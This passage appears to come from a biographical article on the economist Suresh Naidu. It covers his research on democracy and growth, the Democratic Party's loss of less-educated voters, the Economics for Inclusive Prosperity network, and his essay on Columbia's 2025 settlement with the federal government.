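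*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by the same four economists, is about whether democracy makes countries richer. Earlier research had been inconclusive. Robert Barro, for instance, estimated in 1996 that the overall effect was slightly negative.

Democracy's effect on income is hard to measure mainly because dictatorships often fall during economic crises. Indonesia's economy shrank by about 13 percent in 1998, the year President Suharto resigned. Researchers who compare income just before and after such a transition may blame democracy for a slump that began under the dictator, while those who start from the bottom of the slump credit it with a recovery that might have happened under any government.

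The economists used annual data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and compared countries with similar recent economic histories. In simplified form, their main equation is:

$$y_{ct} = \beta D_{ct} + \sum_{j=1}^{4}\gamma_j\, y_{c,t-j} + \alpha_c + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

Here $y_{ct}$ is 100 times the logarithm of GDP per person in country $c$ and year $t$, and $D_{ct}$ is 1 if the country is a democracy and 0 if not. The sum contains GDP per person in each of the previous four years, which accounts for a slump before the transition. The term $\alpha_c$ removes permanent differences between countries, and $\delta_t$ removes the effects of events that affected the whole world in a given year.

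The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.787, so democracy raised GDP per person by about 0.8 percent in the first year. Because income in one year strongly affects income in the next, the gain accumulates. The four $\gamma$ coefficients add up to about 0.963, and the long-run effect is:

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\sum_j \gamma_j} = \frac{0.787}{1-0.963} \approx 21 \text{ percent}$$

Most of the gain arrives within 25 years. It appears to come from more investment and from better schooling and health.

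Controlling for past GDP is not enough if people overthrow a dictator because they expect hard times, or if something else changes at the same moment. The economists therefore also used regional waves of democratization, such as those in Latin America in the 1980s and in Eastern Europe after 1989. A country is more likely to become democratic when its neighbors do, whatever the state of its own economy. This method gave similar results. Its weakness is that neighbors share economic shocks as well as political ones. The collapse of the Soviet Union, for example, changed trade and prices across Eastern Europe while it brought down governments.

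The long-run figure is also very sensitive to how persistent income is. If the $\gamma$ coefficients added up to 0.95 instead of 0.963, the same first-year effect would produce a long-run gain of about 16 percent, and at 0.97 the gain would be 26 percent. Methods of this kind are known to give somewhat biased estimates of persistence. Shuowen Chen, Victor Chernozhukov and Iván Fernández-Val corrected for this bias in *Mastering Panel Metrics* (2019) and found a substantially larger effect of democracy than the original paper had.

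Other researchers doubt that the economists have accounted for the slump. In *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* (2016), a response to an early version of the paper, Julia Ruiz Pozuelo, Amy Slipowitz and Guillermo Vuletin asked 165 experts on particular countries why those countries had become democratic. They separated the transitions that economic turmoil had helped cause from the others. Growth rose only after the transitions linked to turmoil, which suggests that this growth was mostly recovery. The objection is strong, but it depends on the judgments of experts who already knew how each economy had fared after its transition.

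In *Matching Methods for Causal Inference with Time-Series Cross-Sectional Data* (2023), Kosuke Imai, In Song Kim and Erik Wang reanalyzed the data and raised a different problem. They matched each country that gained or lost democracy with countries that had similar histories but had not changed. Over the next few years, countries that lost democracy grew more slowly than their matches, but countries that gained it did little better than theirs. The original equation treats the effects of gaining and losing democracy as equal and opposite, so harm from losing democracy can look like a benefit from gaining it. However, a few years may be too short to see benefits that build up through schooling and investment.

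The evidence that democracy harms growth is now weak, and democracy more likely than not increases growth. But estimates of the gain vary widely, and 20 percent is one of them. There is also stronger evidence that ending a democracy reduces growth than that starting one increases it.

In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (2011), Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Naidu studied companies that had lost property to foreign governments the United States later tried to overthrow. After officials secretly authorized a coup, the share price of a fully nationalized company rose by an average of 9 percent in four days, probably because someone was trading on top-secret information.

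### How the Democrats lost less-educated voters

In rich democracies, parties disagree about how to reduce inequality as well as how far to reduce it. Predistribution changes what people earn, through minimum wages, support for unions, trade protection or guaranteed jobs. Redistribution changes incomes afterward, through taxes and benefits. Economists have often preferred redistribution. A standard argument for free trade, for example, is that it makes the country richer overall, so the government can tax the winners and compensate the losers.

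Kuziemko, Nicolas Longuet-Marx and Naidu examine the political drawbacks of that approach in *Compensate the Losers?*, which first circulated in 2023 and, according to Naidu, is forthcoming in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They first find that, in surveys going back to the 1940s, Americans with less education have been relatively supportive of predistribution, and those with more education of taxes and transfers. This difference has hardly changed in 80 years.

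The Democratic Party's support for predistribution has declined since the 1970s. The three economists connect this decline with the rise of the "New Democrats", a faction of politicians who sought educated voters and were openly skeptical of intervening in markets. Highly educated donors, many of them living outside the candidate's district, also became more important in Democratic primaries, especially for New Democrats.

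Less-educated voters had been the Democratic Party's base for decades and began leaving it in the 1970s. The economists estimate that changing views of the two parties' economic policies account for about half of the shift. Candidates aligned with the New Democrats also drew disproportionately on educated voters, both in surveys and in congressional elections. This comparison among Democrats is useful because it does not depend on how voters felt about the party as a whole.

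The estimate of one half is less certain. People who leave a party for other reasons tend to start disliking its economic policies too, so some of the change in views may have resulted from the switch. Race is the obvious alternative explanation. Kuziemko herself, with Ebonya Washington, found in *Why Did the Democrats Lose the South?* (2018) that the departure of racially conservative whites explained the party's entire decline among white Southerners between 1958 and 1980. Both findings can be right, since one concerns Southern whites and the other less-educated voters nationwide, but the periods they cover overlap.

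Another difficulty is that educated voters also moved toward left-wing parties outside the United States. Amory Gethin, Clara Martínez-Toledano and Thomas Piketty found this shift in nearly all of the 21 Western democracies they studied in *Brahmin Left Versus Merchant Right* (2022). A faction of American politicians cannot have caused the shift in other countries. If left-wing parties there made similar changes to their economic policies, the argument could apply more widely, but American data cannot show whether they did.

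In *Ideas Have Consequences* (2025), Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Naidu studied how a two-week economics course affected US federal judges, almost half of whom attended it. Afterward, those who attended used more economic language in their opinions and ruled against regulators more often. They also became more lenient in antitrust cases and gave criminal defendants longer sentences.

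## Economics for Inclusive Prosperity and other public roles

### How the network began

In early 2018, Naidu attended a Stanford workshop on what should replace neoliberalism, the view that governments should leave most economic decisions to markets. Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist known for criticizing unrestricted globalization, and Gabriel Zucman, who studies tax avoidance and inequality, also attended. Most of the others were historians, sociologists, political scientists and legal scholars. Naidu recalled on the first episode of the podcast Economics for Inclusive Prosperity that nearly everyone blamed economists for the problems of the day.

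He thought they were attacking a stereotype. He said economics had plenty of problems, but not these. Many mainstream economists held egalitarian views and had research supporting them, but they had nowhere to gather, and few people outside the field knew about their work. The Hewlett Foundation, which had run the workshop, was paying for several projects on what might follow neoliberalism, and it agreed to fund a network.

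Naidu, Rodrik and Zucman launched the network Economics for Inclusive Prosperity (EfIP) in early 2019 as co-directors. It has also appeared as "Economists for Inclusive Prosperity". Members write policy briefs, short papers that turn research into a proposal a congressional staffer could follow. The first members were all tenured economists in mainstream fields, and most had never worked in government.

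### The founding essay

Naidu, Rodrik and Zucman made the case for the network in *Economics After Neoliberalism*, an essay in *Boston Review*, which also published responses from other writers. They begin with American problems: the typical worker's wage has stagnated for nearly fifty years, racial wealth gaps persist, and life expectancy has been falling. They believe economists can help solve these problems.

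In "Economics for Inclusive Prosperity," the word "inclusive" means that policymakers should consider how everyone fares, not just the average. If one household in ten gains $100,000 a year and the other nine lose $1,000 each, average income rises by $9,100, although 90 percent of households are worse off. "Inclusive" also means that policymakers should count things that income does not measure, including health, the climate and political rights.

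The three accept that economists have earned some of their bad reputation. Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, two of the twentieth century's most famous economists, helped found the Mont Pelerin Society, whose members campaigned for freer markets and smaller government. Many economists still defend markets in public because they think nobody else will, and leave out the exceptions they discuss with colleagues. Students often finish an introductory course believing that markets always work.

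Naidu, Rodrik and Zucman deny that free-market policies follow from economics, and call neoliberalism a "primitive, simplistic perversion" of the subject. They say the model in which free markets are as efficient as possible dominates only introductory courses, and that later courses spend more time on how markets fail. Conclusions also depend on conditions. A minimum wage reduces employment if employers compete perfectly for workers but may not if they have monopsony power, so economists have to find out which kind of labor market they are studying.

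This flexibility could make economics useless as a guide. Naidu and colleagues quote the economist Carlos Diaz-Alejandro, who wrote in 1975 that any bright graduate student could choose assumptions to support almost any policy. They joke that today the student need not even be that bright. But they answer that economists now have to test their assumptions. In labor economics, public finance and several other fields, more than 60 percent of academic publications use data.

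They also argue that someone has to choose the rules for even a perfectly competitive market. Economists who use a supply-and-demand diagram assume that companies own their assets, courts enforce contracts and customers know what they are buying. Different rules can support an efficient economy while dividing its income differently. Patents, for instance, give inventors rights over a new idea only for a fixed period. The government might likewise keep a share in technologies that grew out of public research. Economists can describe the trade-offs but have no special authority to decide whose interests should count most.

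The three blame many policy failures on "first-best" reasoning, in which an economist finds the ideal solution to one problem and ignores its effects elsewhere. A trade economist may recommend lower tariffs and assume that someone else will compensate workers who lose their jobs. If nobody does, the policy may do more harm than the economist expected. Naidu's later research on the Democratic Party deals with the politics of this problem.

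The last part of the argument concerns power. In his own policy brief, Naidu wrote that there is "no scope for power" under perfect competition and information. An employer has no power over a worker who can get an identical job elsewhere at the same pay. In real economies, some people have much stronger bargaining positions than others. For example, multinational companies can move profits to low-tax countries, while many workers cannot cross a border. The three argue that correcting such imbalances can make an economy both more productive and fairer, and they call policies that do both "free lunches".

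Monopsony shows how this could work. Suppose a firm employs ten people at $10 an hour, each of whom adds $15 to its revenue, and it would have to offer $11 to attract an eleventh. If it must pay everyone the same, the new worker costs $21, which is $11 in wages plus a $1 raise for each of the other ten, so the firm does not hire. If the law sets a minimum wage of $11, the firm has to pay the ten that much anyway, so the eleventh worker costs only $11 and the firm hires, raising both pay and employment.

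A minimum wage of $16 would make every worker in this example unprofitable. The three acknowledge that minimum wages stop being useful above a certain level, and two of the first briefs propose other ways to help better-paid workers. Arindrajit Dube proposed wage boards, which would set minimum pay by industry, occupation and region. Naidu wrote about unions, which face a collective action problem. Everyone covered by a union contract benefits from it, even people who did nothing to win it, so each worker is tempted to leave the effort and risk to others. He discussed how experiments and research on behavior could help unions overcome this.

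Other briefs dealt with taxes and trade rather than wages. Zucman proposed taxing multinational companies according to where they make their sales, because a company can move its profits on paper much more easily than its customers. Rodrik proposed letting countries restrict imports to protect their social standards, if the public broadly supported it. He did not claim that this would make the economy more efficient, and the essay presents his proposal as a sign that many members would give up some efficiency for democracy and equality.

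### Criticisms and replies

In *Economics after Neoliberalism*, a revised version of the essay, Naidu, Rodrik and Zucman (2020) argue that China and India did not follow the neoliberal recipe. The two countries are the obvious counterexamples to an attack on neoliberalism, because both turned toward markets and international trade, and large numbers of very poor people moved into the global middle class. They say the key reforms changed how the state and the economy worked together. They add that if the two countries had failed, neoliberals would have blamed powerful states, industrial policy and barriers to trade.

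The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that China and India prove neoliberalism right. It is weaker on how much markets contributed, because both countries relied on them much more after their reforms than before. If the reforms had failed, opponents of neoliberalism could also have blamed the turn to markets.

Another objection is that the three want economists to contribute to progressive politics but are reluctant to commit explicitly to a set of values. They acknowledge this tension and answer that economists should be open about their values while keeping them separate from what economics can show. Conservatives could use the same tools to weigh tradition, authority and security against growth, as long as their factual claims stand up to peer-reviewed evidence. Naidu reviewed a book by one such conservative, Oren Cass's *The Once and Future Worker*, for *Boston Review* in January 2020.

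Values and evidence are harder to separate than this answer suggests. In *Political Language in Economics* (2024), Naidu, Zubin Jelveh and Bruce Kogut found that economists' political leanings show in the wording of their papers and correlate with the estimates they report. Naidu and colleagues nearly concede this. They criticize the profession for rewarding combativeness and needless mathematics, which they say makes it inhospitable to women and minorities, and they predict that a more diverse profession will reach more diverse policy conclusions.

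The essay also overstates some of its evidence. It lists among recent findings that minimum wages "do not reduce employment". Naidu's own study of San Francisco could not rule out sizable job losses, and economists still disagree about the effects of Seattle's minimum wage. The evidence supports the narrower claim that moderate minimum wages have often raised pay without large job losses.

### The network since 2019

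By 2020 the network was inviting all economists to submit briefs. Ilyana Kuziemko argued for extending Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, to everyone. She expected this to raise middle-class incomes and greatly shrink the private insurance industry. José Azar, Ioana Marinescu and Marshall Steinbaum wrote about using antitrust law in labor markets, a subject Naidu had already written about with Eric Posner and Glen Weyl.

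Under President Biden, American policy moved in the direction the founders wanted. His administration supported unions, took a harder line on large corporations and subsidized chosen industries. Rodrik recalled on Economics for Inclusive Prosperity that he and Naidu had wondered whether they had won. He did not credit the network with the change, and other people had been promoting the same ideas. Donald Trump then returned to office. Naidu said that the founders had always counted democracy as part of inclusive prosperity but had not thought it was in danger in their own countries.

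The podcast began in January 2026, hosted by the journalist Ralph Ranalli. The episode notes of Economics for Inclusive Prosperity describe Rodrik, Naidu and Kuziemko as co-directors, and on the first episode Ranalli also called Atif Mian, a Princeton economist who studies debt, a co-director. Rodrik also named Zucman and Stefanie Stantcheva of Harvard among those involved. The guests' views differ. Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago, for example, argued that antitrust and other rules to promote competition are better tools for fixing capitalism than taxes.

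Naidu used housing to explain what he wants from economists in public debate. He said housing lacks all the conditions that markets need to work well, yet economists who have to answer on the spot say that building more is the only solution. He thought they were probably right about building more, but he also wanted them to know why cities had adopted their housing rules and what other problems the market has.

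He expects younger economists to produce most of the new ideas. They have little career incentive to work on policy before tenure, and he hopes the network can make it safer for them. That would require changing how departments hire and promote people, which is harder than publishing briefs. Rodrik also pointed out that contributing to public debate sometimes means saying things that would not pass peer review at an academic journal. That is in tension with the essay's claim that evidence keeps ideology in check.

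In March 2026, Naidu and Kuziemko appeared on the podcast to discuss their research on the Cold War. They argue that military spending and the draft contributed significantly to economic progress in the decades after the Second World War, when American incomes became much more equal. The Cold War also did terrible harm, including an estimated 14 million deaths in proxy wars. Naidu and Kuziemko suggest that public investment in health care, infrastructure and green energy might bring similar benefits without the wars. This is plausible, but the draft also took young men out of the civilian labor market, which spending on hospitals or solar power would not do.

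### Teaching, research centers and a book

Naidu was helping to change introductory economics before EfIP existed. According to his curriculum vitae, he co-wrote a unit on political economy with Tim Besley and one on inequality with Samuel Bowles for *The Economy*, a free online textbook from the CORE project. Oxford University Press published a print edition in 2017. He has since worked on two shorter CORE texts, one on inequality and one on racial inequality in the United States. The textbook introduces beginners to subjects that EfIP's founders think introductory courses neglect.

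At Columbia, he is a faculty co-director of the Center for Political Economy and co-directs the Columbia Labor Lab. His work there with the sociologist Adam Reich includes *Democracy Denied at the Bedside* (2026), a study of how nursing homes in Minnesota avoid unions, conducted with four other researchers. Naidu's newest grant is for research on the same industry.

Several of his recent papers are about the collective action problem in his policy brief. In one, he, Nikita Raheja, Niharika Singh and Aaron Sojourner study why homecare workers join a union when they could benefit without joining. In another, he, Ellora Derenoncourt, Dube, Singh and Heather Sarsons study how support for unions spreads when workers learn of victories elsewhere. He has also written with Reich and others for *New Labor Forum*, a journal read by union organizers, about how to use data to organize service workers.

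He is also writing a book, *Terms of Service: Free and Unfree Labor from American Slavery to Amazon Mechanical Turk*, which was under contract with Harvard University Press as of January 2025. Its subject spans much of his research.

### Automation and AI

Statements about automation or AI by Naidu alone are hard to find. In the founding essay, he, Rodrik and Zucman warned that automation and digitization could disrupt labor markets even more in the years ahead. In the 2020 version, Naidu and colleagues cited AI as one reason it matters who holds property rights in new technologies. Rodrik, rather than Naidu, talked about AI on the first podcast episode.

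Naidu and Kuziemko used AI to help extract data from boxes of old paper records for their research on the Cold War.

His home page at Columbia SIPA lists a paper with Gina Markov and Emma Tristan Du Puy, *The Worker's Brain Under the Expert's Cap*. According to its subtitle, the paper covers occupation codes, tacit knowledge and the wage structure. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse. The paper may be relevant to automation because jobs that depend on tacit knowledge may be harder to automate, but neither the title nor the subtitle mentions automation or AI.

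### The Columbia settlement

In July 2025, Columbia agreed to pay the federal government $200 million over three years and a further $21 million to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to settle the Trump administration's complaints about antisemitism on campus and other civil rights issues. Earlier that year, the administration had revoked more than $430 million in federal funds. Claire Shipman, the university's acting president, said the agreement protected Columbia's values and would get its research partnership with the government "back on track".

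In *Columbia's Administrators are Fooling Themselves*, a *New York Times* essay, Naidu (2025) argued that Columbia's deal with the government would not stop the government's retaliation. He expected officials to invent new violations and continue their attacks. He wrote that a binding contract with the government was "a fantasy" because the government too often acted without any check from the law. He suggested that donors and university leaders consider moving more of Columbia's scholarly work abroad. Matthew Connelly, another Columbia professor, had written an essay that April against boycotting the university.

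The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published a hostile response, *$221 Mil Deal With Trump 'Won't End Columbia's Torture,' Professor Wails*. It presented the essay as one of several attacks by professors on Columbia's efforts to fight antisemitism. But the passages it quoted are about whether the government would keep its word, not about how the university should protect Jewish students.

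The settlement payments come to about half of the money that the administration had revoked, so Columbia would benefit financially from settling if it recovered more than half and kept it. Naidu objects that no agreement could guarantee this. Moving research abroad, as he proposes instead, would be slow and would do little for laboratories that depend on American grants.
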